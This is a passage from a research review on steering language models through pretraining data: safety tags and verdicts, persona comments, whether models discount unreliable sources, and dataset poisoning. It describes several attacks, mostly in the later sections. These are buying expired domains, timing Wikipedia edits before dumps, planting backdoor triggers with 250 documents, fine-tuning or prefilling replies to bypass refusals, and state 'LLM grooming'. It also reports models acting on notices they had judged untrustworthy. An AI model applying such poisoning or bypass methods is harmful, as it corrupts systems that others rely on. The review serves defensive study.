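| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
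| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus unsafe text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tokens | about 8% |

Removing unsafe text with no other change made the model slightly worse, which supports keeping it in some form. Much of the improvement came from rewritten and added text, before the team used any warnings. The rate was about 30 per cent when they added warnings only during fine-tuning, compared with about 8 per cent when they added them in pretraining.

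Immediately after post-training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request, so the special pretraining had no visible benefit. The difference appeared only after a small amount of harmless training on mathematics. The benefit therefore lasted through both post-training and the mathematics training.

Studies disagree about whether this approach makes models refuse more harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Maini and colleagues found no increase. But when Minder and colleagues tested the released model on other prompts of this kind, it refused 33.2 per cent of them, roughly twice as many as their own models did. When they post-trained it on their own data instead, it refused 17.3 per cent but was easier to trick into harmful answers.

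### Teaching the model to judge as it writes

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) divided documents into passages of about 100 words and put a verdict after each one, so that the model would learn to judge what it had just written. A warning at a random point doesn't teach this, because it may come before the harmful words or after them. A small classifier wrote the verdicts, which were either "safe" or "unsafe" with the type of harm. After each unsafe verdict, the team added a marker that normally ends a text, so that the model would learn to stop there. They call this method Safety Reflection Pretraining.

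They first compared it with filtering in an invented medical world. The harmless texts described side effects, such as drug B leading to heart failure. The harmful ones reversed this, naming drug B to somebody who wanted to cause heart failure. Even after the researchers removed every harmful text, the model could still work out many of the harmful answers from the side effects. The table gives the rate of harmful answers when an attacker wrote the first words of the reply, and the rate after further training on harmless data.

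| Pretraining data | Attacker starts the reply | After further training | Correct answers to safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts removed | 30.6% | 43.2% | about 73% |
| All mentions of harmful outcomes removed | near 0% | near 0% | 53.9% |
| Harmful texts removed, verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75.0% |

This experiment shows that verdicts can prevent harm that a filter misses. It doesn't compare labels with removal, because the model with verdicts also trained on filtered data. The models had only 135 million parameters, and in their world harmful answers could be deduced directly from safe facts, which isn't true of flattery or insults.

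Li and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on real web text and included the same kind of verdicts in its post-training. They then fine-tuned it on harmful questions and answers, as an attacker might. It complied with 7 per cent of harmful requests, while an ordinary model with safety training complied with more than 75 per cent. The *Safety Pretraining* model complied with more than 60 per cent, even with SafeBeam, but its comparison with Li and colleagues' model is loose because the two had different training data.

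A model trained on verdicts in both pretraining and post-training caught 91.2 per cent of unsafe answers, compared with 80.4 per cent for one trained on them only in post-training. If a model had learned to write verdicts only in post-training, the attacker's fine-tuning quickly erased that behaviour.

So the gain lasts through post-training if that training also uses verdicts. The model writes the verdicts itself, so nobody has to put a tag in the prompt. However, the 7 per cent figure depends on two precautions by the company running the model. It mixes about 30 of its own examples into the attacker's data, and it starts every reply with the marker that introduces a verdict. Without these precautions, which anyone who downloads the model can skip, the rate rose to 79.5 per cent.

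### Adding a second speaker

In Synthetic Persona Pretraining, Minder and colleagues label text by adding a comment to it. A language model reads the start of a document and writes a short first-person comment, guided by a written list of values that the team calls a constitution. A special token before the comment marks the change of speaker. The model being trained learns to predict both the document and the comment, so it trains on an abusive post together with a comment that objects to it.

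The team added comments to about 10 per cent of the documents. They chose everything the safety classifier rated as harmful and an equal amount of harmless text, so that the comments would not all be about harm. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about half a per cent of the training text. The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens.

Some of the moral dilemmas about AI included a harmful act as one of the two options, such as hiding fabricated results in a drug trial. After the same post-training, the model trained on comments from the start chose the harmful option 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. The filtered model showed no such improvement. Adding comments only at the end of pretraining didn't help with the dilemmas either, although it made the model harder to trick into answering harmful requests. As in *Alignment Pretraining*,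 these figures measure which option the model gave a higher probability, and they come from single training runs.

In a smaller experiment, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens, the researchers kept the comments but did not train the model to predict the harmful documents. Its score for following the constitution fell close to that of the ordinary model. Third-person comments and neutral summaries did little better. It apparently mattered that the model learned both the bad text and an objection to it written in the voice the model would later use as an assistant.

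The gain on the dilemmas survived post-training only when the example answers were in the same voice as the comments. It disappeared with ordinary answers from existing datasets. Minder and colleagues found more direct evidence that effects can survive post-training. They removed every post-training example that cited a chosen article of the constitution. On average, the finished assistant still cited these articles 21 per cent as often as before, whereas an ordinary model never cited them.

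The speaker token is part of the assistant's chat format, so users don't have to supply it. When the team replaced it with a plain label during testing, the assistant kept nearly the same values but became much easier to trick into giving harmful answers. Further training on chemistry lessons also weakened refusals in every model, and mixing in a few thousand safety examples restored them. The team has not yet tested reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily. It could weaken the link between the assistant and the voice it learned in pretraining.

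### A trust score as the tag

None of these experiments used a graded trust score as the tag. The closest is the fine scale in *Beyond URLs*, but it rates educational value. FineWeb-Edu had also already removed the lowest-scoring pages, so the model was not trained on examples of very low scores. A developer who wanted to use trust scores to request reliable text would have to keep unreliable text in the training data and tag it with low scores.

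If trust scores behaved like quality scores, a scale with many steps would work better than a few broad grades such as "high" and "low". A domain's trust score adds no information about a large website if the training text already includes the site's address, because the model can learn what that site is like from thousands of documents. The score could help more with small sites, by grouping a blog of twelve posts with other sites of similar reliability. But raters have mostly not scored small sites, so many documents would be labelled "unrated" or carry an uncertain prediction.

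On a page like the Gazette's, a trust tag would have the same weakness as a web address, because it would cover both the article and the abusive comments. If the whole page were tagged 0.9, the model would learn to associate high trust with abuse as well as reliable reporting, and a developer who put 0.9 in the prompt would be prompting for both. The comments would need a separate label for conduct.

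## Whether models learn to discount unreliable sources

A source tag lets a developer ask a trained model for one kind of text. It might also help the model learn, during training, to discount unreliable sources. A model that reads the address cures.example before the claim that a herb cures cancer could learn what sellers of fake cures write without learning to treat the claim as true. A developer could then keep unreliable text in the training data, and the model would still give patients sound answers without being asked for reliable text.

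A model that discounts unreliable sources would absorb less from a claim because of the tag in front of it. The training objective doesn't require this, since it only rewards predicting the words on the page. One study nevertheless found the effect with artificial data, while another found almost no sign of it in documents that resemble web pages.

### Random tags that mark true and false definitions

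The positive result comes from *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024). In implicit meta-learning, ordinary training changes how strongly a model later learns from text with a given marker, without the special algorithms other researchers have designed to make models learn better in future.

The team replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random strings, or aliases. Some of the training text was questions and answers about an alias, such as what xyz did (she was a queen). The rest was definitions, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", which links xyz to Cleopatra. The first word, "qwerty", is a tag that represents the source. The tags were random strings too, so the model could not have learned from pretraining which source to trust. The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8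 billion parameters, in two stages.

| | Definitions with the reliable tag | Definitions with the unreliable tag | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one | Name the right person | Name the wrong person | Included |
| Stage two | Name the right person | Name the right person | Left out |

In stage one, a thousand people had definitions with the reliable tag and another thousand had definitions with the unreliable tag. The model trained on five questions about each person, and the team held back a sixth for testing. Definitions with the reliable tag helped the model predict the answers. Definitions with the unreliable tag did not, because if one defined abc as Socrates, the answers about abc described somebody else.

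Stage two used new people and new aliases, and the tags were the only clue to which definitions to use. When tested on the new aliases, the model answered more questions correctly if the definition had the reliable tag, although the definitions with the other tag were now just as accurate. The result is an average over 20 runs, each with new aliases, new tags and a new division of the people into groups. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as "small but significant".

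During training, the model's prediction error was practically the same on definitions with the unreliable tag as on the others, so it had learned to reproduce both kinds. But it made less use of those with the unreliable tag when it answered questions. The gap was wider when the team asked directly for the name behind an alias, although the model got fewer of those questions right overall.

### What the effect depends on

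The effect became noticeable in models with about one billion parameters and grew with size. This may be because the task requires background knowledge that small models often lack, such as the fact that Socrates did not live in Britain. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models. A tiny model trained from scratch on lists of numbers showed a weak version, so the effect doesn't require pretraining on ordinary text.

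The effect depended heavily on word order. It was strong when the person's name came last, but absent on the direct questions when the name came before the alias. This fits an earlier finding, the reversal curse, that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". Putting the tag at the end also removed the effect on the direct questions and weakened it on the others. If the same is true of web documents, developers should put the source before the text.

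The team also varied how well the tags predicted which definitions were right. When a tag was right only half the time, the model ignored it, and it treated the two tags more differently as they became more informative. When the tags were right 95 per cent of the time, the model used wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than right definitions with the unreliable one, even though it had trained on answers that showed which were right. A model could therefore be more likely to learn a mistake if it comes from a source with an excellent record.

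In stage two, Krasheninnikov and colleagues also gave some definitions a third tag that the model had never seen. On the direct questions, the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one, even though the new tag had no track record. They are unsure why. When they trained on the text from both stages together, the model did better with the reliable tag. If models also favoured unfamiliar websites over reliable ones, a scammer could gain credibility by moving to a new domain.

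Part of the explanation for implicit meta-learning may lie in gradients. The gradient g of a piece of text is the direction in which changing the parameters increases the model's prediction error on that text fastest. A training step on a definition changes the parameters by −η · g(definition), where η is the learning rate. For a small step,

change in error on a question ≈ −η · g(definition) · g(question).

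Learning the definition also improves the answer if the two gradients point in similar directions, but if they are perpendicular, the model can memorise the definition without answering any better. The team measured these directions after stage one, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions. The gradients of definitions with the reliable tag were already better aligned with those of the matching questions. It is still unclear why stage one has this effect.

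In this experiment, a source is reliable if its definitions agree with the rest of the training data. On the web, claims can agree with each other and still be false. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that popular conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could support one another and make their sources look reliable.

The experiment also gives little reason to expect models to discount bad conduct. A model learns how reliable a tag is from whether the definitions marked with it help or hurt its predictions of answers elsewhere in the data. An insult in the Gazette's comments contains no claim that other documents could confirm or contradict. If a model learned to trust gazette.example because of its accurate reporting, nothing in that process would lead it to learn less rudeness from the same site.

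### Documents that say they are false

The training text in *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) was more natural than a random string before a three-word definition, which looks little like a web page. Synthetic document finetuning, the method used in the paper, trains a model on machine-written articles, textbook passages and other documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Most of the experiments trained the assistant Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

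Researchers tested 24 false claims that ranged from plausible news to blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. To see how deeply a model had absorbed a claim, they checked whether it used the claim in related tasks and defended it when challenged. For example, a model trained on the claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F might use that temperature when writing code for a smart oven. Training on the false claims usually worked, although the blatant ones were less robust.

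The team then rewrote the documents to make their sources look more or less credible. In separate tests, they added warnings that the documents were false.

| Change to the training text | Effect on belief in the false claim |
|---|---|
| Well-known, credible people and institutions | None |
| Invented but believable people and institutions | None |
| No people or institutions | None |
| Everyday language in place of technical terms | Weaker on some tests |
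| A warning that the document is false | Weaker only for blatant claims |
| A warning that also lists the false parts | Weaker only for blatant claims |
| Conversations with an instruction to pretend | No lasting belief |

Everyday language may have mattered for reasons other than credibility. The largest drop was on a test that shows the model a detailed technical description of the claim, and this description resembles the original documents more than the simplified ones. The rewriting also made many documents more generic.

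More surprisingly, training on the false documents made the model believe their plausible claims even when the documents carried warnings. One warning said that the document was synthetic and had been put into the training data to make language models believe something false. When the team showed the model these documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it easily detected the warning and identified them as false. Labelling each text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan" made a difference only to the blatantly false claims.

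These results count against the hope that a model will discount sources with low trust scores, but three features of the credibility test limit what we can conclude. First, nothing in this training taught the model that the people and institutions named in a document predict whether its claims hold up, so Llama would have had to learn this in pretraining. In the definitions experiment, the whole of stage one taught that lesson.

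The second is that the documents named a respected source, an unknown one or none at all, but never a publisher notorious for hoaxes. A model might trust a famous university and an unfamiliar institute equally but still discount a site with a long record of lies.

The third is the amount of text. Models typically came to believe a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, but the credibility test used the full set of 40,000. If each document from an unknown institute were only half as persuasive as one from a famous university, a model trained on 40,000 documents from either source might still believe the claim, and the test would miss the difference. A test with 3,000 documents would be more likely to reveal it.

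It is also unclear whether a model would behave better if it believed a source's claims less strongly. In *Knowingly Wrong*, models that stated a falsehood misbehaved more when they still represented the true fact. A warning might therefore make a model's behaviour worse if the model kept repeating a claim it did not believe.

### Why pretending worked

Only the instruction to pretend completely stopped the model from absorbing the false claim. For this test, the researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents. Each conversation began with a description of the false world, a statement that it was false and an instruction to act as if it were true. The answers that followed treated the claim as fact. When the researchers removed this opening after training, the model no longer gave answers based on the claim.

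Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model learned the answers as part of a role, so training changed how it behaves when pretending but not its ordinary, truthful behaviour. They did not look inside the model to test this. The format also mattered, because the same kind of instruction at the top of a document weakened belief but did not always prevent it.

There may be a simpler reason as well. In training, the immediate upward push on the score of the correct next token is proportional to

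1 − P(token | everything before it).

If the model gives the false word a probability of 0.01, training pushes it toward that word with a strength of 0.99. If an instruction has already raised the probability to 0.9, the push is only 0.1. An assistant that follows instructions well can predict most of the answers once it has read a description of the false world and an instruction to pretend, so it has little left to learn. A short warning that a document is false leaves more to learn, because it does not reveal which false claim comes next.

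This can't be the whole explanation, because the longer warnings also summarised the false claims, and the model still absorbed the plausible ones. Perhaps the model made less use of a summary in a warning than of an instruction in a conversation. Either way, a low trust score provides much less information than a description of the false world. It marks the page as probably wrong without indicating what the page will say or giving the model a role to play.

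### When a belief stays with its tag

A tag that reveals more can confine a belief, at least under some training settings. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted one model that would accept any claim a researcher put inside a tag. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on machine-written documents about many false claims. Each document followed a tag that stated its claim, such as that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had disappeared. The model read the tag but did not learn to produce it.

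While choosing a learning rate, they checked whether the model also believed the claims without the tag. With the tag, belief rose within 64 steps to the same level at all three rates.

| Learning rate | With the claim in the tag | Without the tag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00006 | Belief rises | Same as before training |
| 0.00012 | Belief rises | Belief rises |
| 0.00024 | Belief rises | Belief rises |

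The claim stayed confined to its tag only at the lowest rate. A developer relying on this would need to check it for every training run, since the right rate probably depends on the model and the data. The result also provides little evidence about trust scores, because this tag states the claim itself rather than rating a source. Once the model has read from the tag that the Great Red Spot has disappeared, it can predict much of the document, so training puts less pressure on it to change what it does when the tag is absent.

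Slocum and colleagues also put a tag in front of every document, but theirs carried no information about the claim. It was meant to stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. This worked fairly well, especially in combination with ordinary web pages, but had little effect on whether the model believed the claim when asked about the subject. A developer testing a source tag should therefore ask direct questions, because a model that never mentions a fake cure unprompted may still recommend it to a patient who asks.

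### When the text has no source label

Most training text has no source label, yet models correctly answer many questions on which web pages disagree. Part of the reason is that the right answer is often more common. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) removed that advantage by training small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

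Researchers usually measure a model's preference by comparing the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. This comparison is misleading if there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose a problem has 12 of them, and a model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong. It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 evenly among the wrong ones, so each gets about 0.04. The correct answer is then 12 times as probable as any single wrong answer, although the model has no preference for correct solutions.

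Krestnikov instead adds up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the program generating the errors could produce:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(wrong answer)].

In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), or 50 per cent, which correctly indicates no preference. The table compares the two measures across model sizes. In the random-error columns, each problem has its own unrelated mistake. In the last column, the same false rule produces the wrong solution to every problem of a given type, and the figures cover only problems whose correct and wrong solutions are equally long.

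| Parameters | Random errors: correct answer beats one wrong answer | Random errors: share of correct answer | One false rule: share of correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

The usual measure suggests a strong preference for correct answers at every model size. The share shows a preference only in the largest of these models, where it is nine percentage points above chance instead of 37. The low shares in the smaller models do not mean that they prefer errors, because small models also assign probability to wrong answers that never appeared in training. On a second set of problems, models with 12 million parameters or more preferred the correct answer.

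When one false rule produced the wrong answers, models of every size showed no preference for the truth. Repetition also sharply increased the preference for consistent errors. The model preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of pairs when 60 per cent of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90 per cent of pairs when 80 per cent did. Comparing pairs is fair here because each problem has only one wrong answer.

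Krestnikov also found that models did not favour original Wikipedia paragraphs over versions in which a program had consistently swapped names, so that every mention of France became Japan. The one exception to this pattern was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a calculation, where the models modestly favoured the correct answer. So models sometimes favour the truth even when the errors follow a single consistent rule, and it isn't clear what makes the difference.

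A further experiment suggests that the predictability of wrong answers matters. Each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers. In one version, the program picked among them at random. In another, it followed a learnable pattern, choosing the wrong answer according to the last digit of a number in the problem. In a model with 474 million parameters, the share of the correct answer was 54.9 per cent with random picks and 43.4 per cent with the pattern. Results were similar in models with up to three billion parameters. Even with the pattern, the correct answer remained more probable than the wrong answer the pattern selected. The pattern may therefore have lowered the model's confidence in the correct answer without leading it to adopt the false system.

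The paper's title refers to the idea that models prefer the truth because true statements are easier to compress into general rules. Krestnikov now treats this idea as unproven. An earlier version of the paper presented two experiments as evidence for it, but their apparent effects disappeared when Krestnikov measured the share, and the current version withdraws the claim.

These are small models trained on artificial problems, but the results point to a gap that trust scores might fill. Even without a label, a careless blogger who makes a different mistake on every page would be at a slight disadvantage, but a group of websites that all repeat the same false story about a vaccine would not. Implicit meta-learning might not help either, because those websites confirm one another's claims. A rating based on fact-checkers' research would add information that the model can't get from agreement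 between pages. A developer can use the rating to remove the pages, whether or not the model would ever learn to use it from a tag.

### Reading a source and learning from it

Models can handle sources better when the text is in the prompt. In one version of their experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues put the definition directly before each question. After stage one, the model relied on new definitions with the reliable tag and ignored those with the unreliable one. When Sutradhar and Roger put a false claim in the prompt of the original Qwen3-8B, the model sometimes went along with it but almost always said that the claim came from the prompt. After training on documents, models often presented such claims as their own knowledge.

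Gustaf Ahdritz and Anat Kleiman created the Synthetic Media Literacy Test (SMeL Test, 2025) to measure whether assistants ignore untrustworthy material in a prompt. None of the models they tested did so consistently. Models that reason before answering tended to score higher, but larger models did not always outscore smaller ones.

An assistant that reads a dubious page can compare it with other pages, reason about who wrote it and mention its doubts. But during pretraining, the training program adjusts the parameters without giving the model a chance to reject the page first. That would explain how Llama could recognise a false document when asked and still absorb its claims in training. It also means that a good score on a test like SMeL is no evidence that a model discounted bad sources while learning.

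A developer can make some use of the skill before training, as with the verdicts and first-person comments on harmful text. The developer could add a similar comment to a sales page, explaining why the herb does not cure cancer. Unlike a warning at the top, this would give the model a true claim to learn alongside the false one. These experiments did not test whether that would be enough to keep the model from absorbing the false claim.

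### What could reconcile the results

The results of the two main experiments may be compatible. The random tags had only a small effect, even after the model had trained on thousands of examples that showed which tag to trust. The warnings and famous names came without such examples and were placed in front of a huge number of documents that all agreed. Models could have slightly discounted unreliable sources in both experiments, with the effect visible only in the first.

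MeCo's models could have learned the track records of websites, because they were trained with web addresses from the beginning. Gao and colleagues measured the models' general ability and the toxicity of their output, but did not test whether the models discounted new claims from unreliable addresses.

One experiment could combine the two approaches. Researchers would invent two publishers, the Herald and the Courier, and write realistic articles for both. In stage one, other documents would confirm the Herald's claims and contradict the Courier's. In stage two, each publisher would make new claims that no other document mentioned, and the researchers would then ask the model about those claims without naming a publisher. They would need to repeat the test with several learning rates and different numbers of articles, since a discount that is clear after 500 articles might disappear after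 40,000.

If the model believed the Herald more, the lack of a track record probably explains the result in *Believe It or Not*. If it believed both equally, implicit meta-learning may be too weak to matter outside artificial data. Adding a third publisher with no track record would test whether the puzzling advantage of the new tag also occurs in ordinary prose.

The researchers should also start from more than one pretraining checkpoint. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found that some kinds of generalisation come and go during pretraining, even while a model's scores on common tests stay stable. One test measured whether a model can tell surprising truths from common misconceptions. Another measured whether it can identify a city after training only on statements of its distance from other cities, which requires combining facts from separate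 documents, as the use of aliases does. Results on both rose and fell sharply between nearby checkpoints, so a discount found at one might be missing from the next.

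## How trust scores fail: manipulation, and bad conduct in reliable sources

If models don't learn to discount unreliable sources by themselves, developers have to do it with trust scores. Anyone who wants to influence a model then has a reason to get text into the training data with a high trust score.

### Borrowed reputations

Poisoning a dataset means planting text or images in it to change the models that train on it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how outsiders could poison ten large datasets. Each dataset was a list of image addresses with labels or captions, and users downloaded the images later. Anyone who bought an expired domain on the list could choose what users downloaded from it. An attacker could control at least 0.01 per cent of any of the datasets for less than $60 a year.

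The researchers bought some of the domains but planted nothing on them. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have altered. They also looked for signs of a real attack in two of the datasets and found none.

Someone who buys a domain can't change the pages that a text archive like Common Crawl has already collected, because the archive stores copies of them. But the next crawl will collect the buyer's pages, and they will get the former owner's trust score until somebody revises it.

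Another attack needs only a few minutes' access. Wikipedia regularly publishes copies of all its articles, and developers train on these because it forbids crawling the live site. The copying program works through the articles in a predictable order, so a vandal can change an article shortly before it is copied. Even if an editor soon removes the change, it stays in the published copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could get changes into 6.5 per cent of English articles. Bans and limits on editing would probably lower this figure.

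A trust score would miss both attacks, because they exploit a reputation that somebody else earned. The best defence is for developers to cancel a domain's score when registration records show a new owner, and for Wikipedia to hold each copy back for a day and apply its trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. The researchers estimate that editors would catch 90 per cent of bad edits in time with a one-day delay, compared with 50 per cent with a five-minute delay.

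When a dataset is a list of web addresses, storing a hash of each file makes any later change detectable, including harmless ones. In one dataset, 2.9 million of the original images were still online but only 1.1 million matched their hashes, so a strict check would have discarded 62 per cent of the surviving images.

### How much text an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a few planted pages can affect a model when mixed with billions of others. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document began normally, then gave a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after the trigger.

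At every model size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens. That model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not dilute the effect.

It is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish after a rare phrase, since nothing else in the data contradicts it. Teaching a false belief or a habit of flattery would probably take more documents, because it has to compete with a lot of other text. Slocum and colleagues typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to make an already trained assistant believe a false claim. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened a related backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German.

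Souly and colleagues also tested something closer to bad conduct by fine-tuning an assistant to obey harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. But developers often get fine-tuning examples from contractors, and a trust score for websites would not help with those.

If an attack's success depends on the number of documents, a filter that removes most of an attacker's pages may only force the attacker to publish more. An attacker who needs 250 documents to get through, and expects the filter to remove 90 per cent, can publish 2,500. The table shows which routes a trust score would block if the developer removes everything that scores below 0.5.

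| Where the attacker publishes | Trust score | Removed? |
|---|---|---|
| On an expired newspaper domain | The newspaper's old score | Not until someone rates the site again |
| In a timed Wikipedia edit | Wikipedia's | No |
| On a respected blogging platform | The platform's | No |
| On a new domain | None | Depends on the default score |
| On a known propaganda site | Low | Yes |

### The dispute over the Pravda network

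The last row of the table has a real example, the Pravda network. This group of about 150 websites republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet The Decoder reports that one of its sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project suspected that the articles were really meant for chatbots, and called this tactic "LLM grooming".

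Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) questioned ten chatbots for NewsGuard about 15 false stories that a Moscow-based network had spread. They reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods 33 per cent of the time.

NewsGuard's business is rating news sites, so it stands to gain if AI companies come to see unreliable sites as a threat. On the page announcing the audit, readers must give their contact details before they can download the report, and NewsGuard invites them to ask about working with the company. The audit could still be right, but NewsGuard's commercial interest is a good reason to want the full list of questions and the scoring rules.

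Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) say in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that NewsGuard published neither. They add that the audit used obscure questions and counted an answer as repeating a claim even when the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. In their own test, they put 13 questions to four chatbots eight times each. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5 per cent, supported the false claim. The table shows how many linked to a Pravda site.

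| Type of question | Answers | Answers linking to a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that the press has widely debunked | 96 | 0 |
| NewsGuard's questions | 160 | 14 |
| Details found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

Just four of the 34 answers with links used the links to support the false claim. About a third of the others presented the Pravda story as one side of "conflicting reports".

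Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources have barely covered. A chatbot that searches for an invented biological laboratory in Armenia may find only the Pravda story. They argue that successful grooming would have produced links in answers to all kinds of questions.

The existence of data voids doesn't rule out grooming. Flooding the web should work best where few others have written anything, so both explanations predict links on obscure topics and none on well-covered ones. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not the Western press has covered it, so it doesn't seem to target the gaps. But a publisher that floods every topic will fill some gaps anyway. The researchers also call their study preliminary, with few questions, all in English.

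Neither study shows how the network affected any model's training. The chatbots in the second study could search the web, and a chatbot that links to a page has probably just found it by searching. NewsGuard's own summary mentions the "retrieved data" of chatbots, while Meduza (2025) reported that the articles had entered the training data. To test whether the articles affected training, researchers would have to turn search off and compare models trained with and without the network's pages.

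*Friend or Foe?* (2026) examined four open models, which answer from their training unless connected to a search engine. Developers had fine-tuned all four from the same base model for different language communities. The model for Ukrainian users was the least resistant to Russian disinformation when questioned in Russian, and the model for Russian users rejected it most strongly. The models shared a base, so these differences must come from later training, which website scores don't govern.

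Trust scores can help with live search, because a company can immediately drop a low-rated site from its search results without retraining the model. Showing the model a page with a low rating may not stop the model from acting on it. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) had five models rate false notices, some of which demanded payments or passwords, and then gave the models a user's request to act. The models took the harmful action on 27 to 99 per cent of the notices they had rated untrustworthy.

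### Blocking a known network

At least one developer has blocked the Pravda network before training. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, describe a model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages. They removed the network along with other domains that appear on lists of disinformation sites or fall under European Union sanctions. The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so they sorted it into 200 topics and removed those with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT people, which made up about 5 per cent of the Russian documents. They report tests of language skills, school knowledge and translation, which don't show whether the filtering made the model less likely to repeat propaganda.

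Propaganda can also spread from a blocked site to a trusted one. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors regularly cited Pravda sites. The Wikipedia articles containing those citations carry Wikipedia's score. A method like TrustRank would also pass some of Wikipedia's trust to the Pravda network through the links, unless the developer ignored them.

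New sites are even harder to score, because a crawler can reach them before any rater has assessed them. In October 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* described a website for a supposed American think tank that published more than half a million words in nine days, without bylines. According to a researcher at the Quincy Institute, an advertising firm built the site with money from the Israeli government.

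A developer can still look for warning signs across a whole topic. Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026), in *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models*, suggest flagging topics that mainly low-ranked sites discuss. A person would then check a sudden burst of reports on one subject from an unknown publisher. This check is necessary because the same rule would flag a village dispute that only two local blogs cover. Trust scores are therefore most useful against known sites, which the developer can block with little effort.

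### Bad conduct in accurate sources

Even if nobody manipulated the scores, much of the bad conduct in the training data would come from sources that deserve high scores. A court judgment in a fraud case may quote the letters that fooled the victims. A history of a dictatorship reproduces its propaganda, and a newspaper prints one politician's insults about another. Novels contain long stretches of persuasive lying, and they mostly make no factual claims that could lower a publisher's score.

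How much a trust filter removes depends on how the behaviour is spread between sources. Let q be the share of documents from low-scored domains, a the share of those that show the behaviour, and b the share of all other documents that show it. Removing every low-scored domain then removes this fraction of the behaviour:

qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dataset has a million documents. Low-scored domains supply 2 per cent of them, or 20,000, and 10 per cent of these, or 2,000, show deceit. The other 980,000 come from better sources, and only 1 per cent of them show deceit, but that is 9,800 documents. Removing every low-scored domain would remove 2,000 of the 11,800 documents that show deceit, or about 17 per cent, even though deceit is ten times as common on those domains.

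Other invented numbers give very different answers.

| Low-scored share of documents | Deceit in low-scored documents | Deceit in the rest | Deceit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 1% | 17% |
| 2% | 49% | 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 53% |
| 2% | 10% | 0.1% | 67% |

Document length matters too. In the first row, if the deceitful documents from better sources were three times as long as the others, the filter would remove only 6 per cent of the deceitful text.

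A supporter of trust scoring can fairly object that this count gives a court judgment about a fraud the same weight as the fraud itself. The judgment describes and condemns deceit, while a scam site tries to deceive the reader. Suppose that 80 per cent of the 9,800 documents from better sources only describe deceit, and that all 2,000 from low-scored domains try to deceive the reader. The filter would then remove 2,000 of the 3,960 deceptive documents, or just over half.

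The evidence is mixed on whether this distinction affects a model. Minder and colleagues found that models made better choices when they read harmful text together with a first-person objection to it. A court judgment that quotes a fraudster and then convicts him is similar. But Tice and colleagues improved a model's choices by removing text about misbehaving AI, much of which comes from respectable novels and research papers.

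Researchers could replace the invented numbers with real ones by sampling documents at each level of trust and having people mark which ones describe deceit and which are themselves deceitful. If most of the deceitful documents came from low-scored sites, the case for trust scoring would be much stronger than it looks from the 17 per cent figure.

### Writers whom nobody has rated

An honest new local newspaper, like the fake think tank, has a young domain, few incoming links and no rating, so a default score will usually keep both or remove both.

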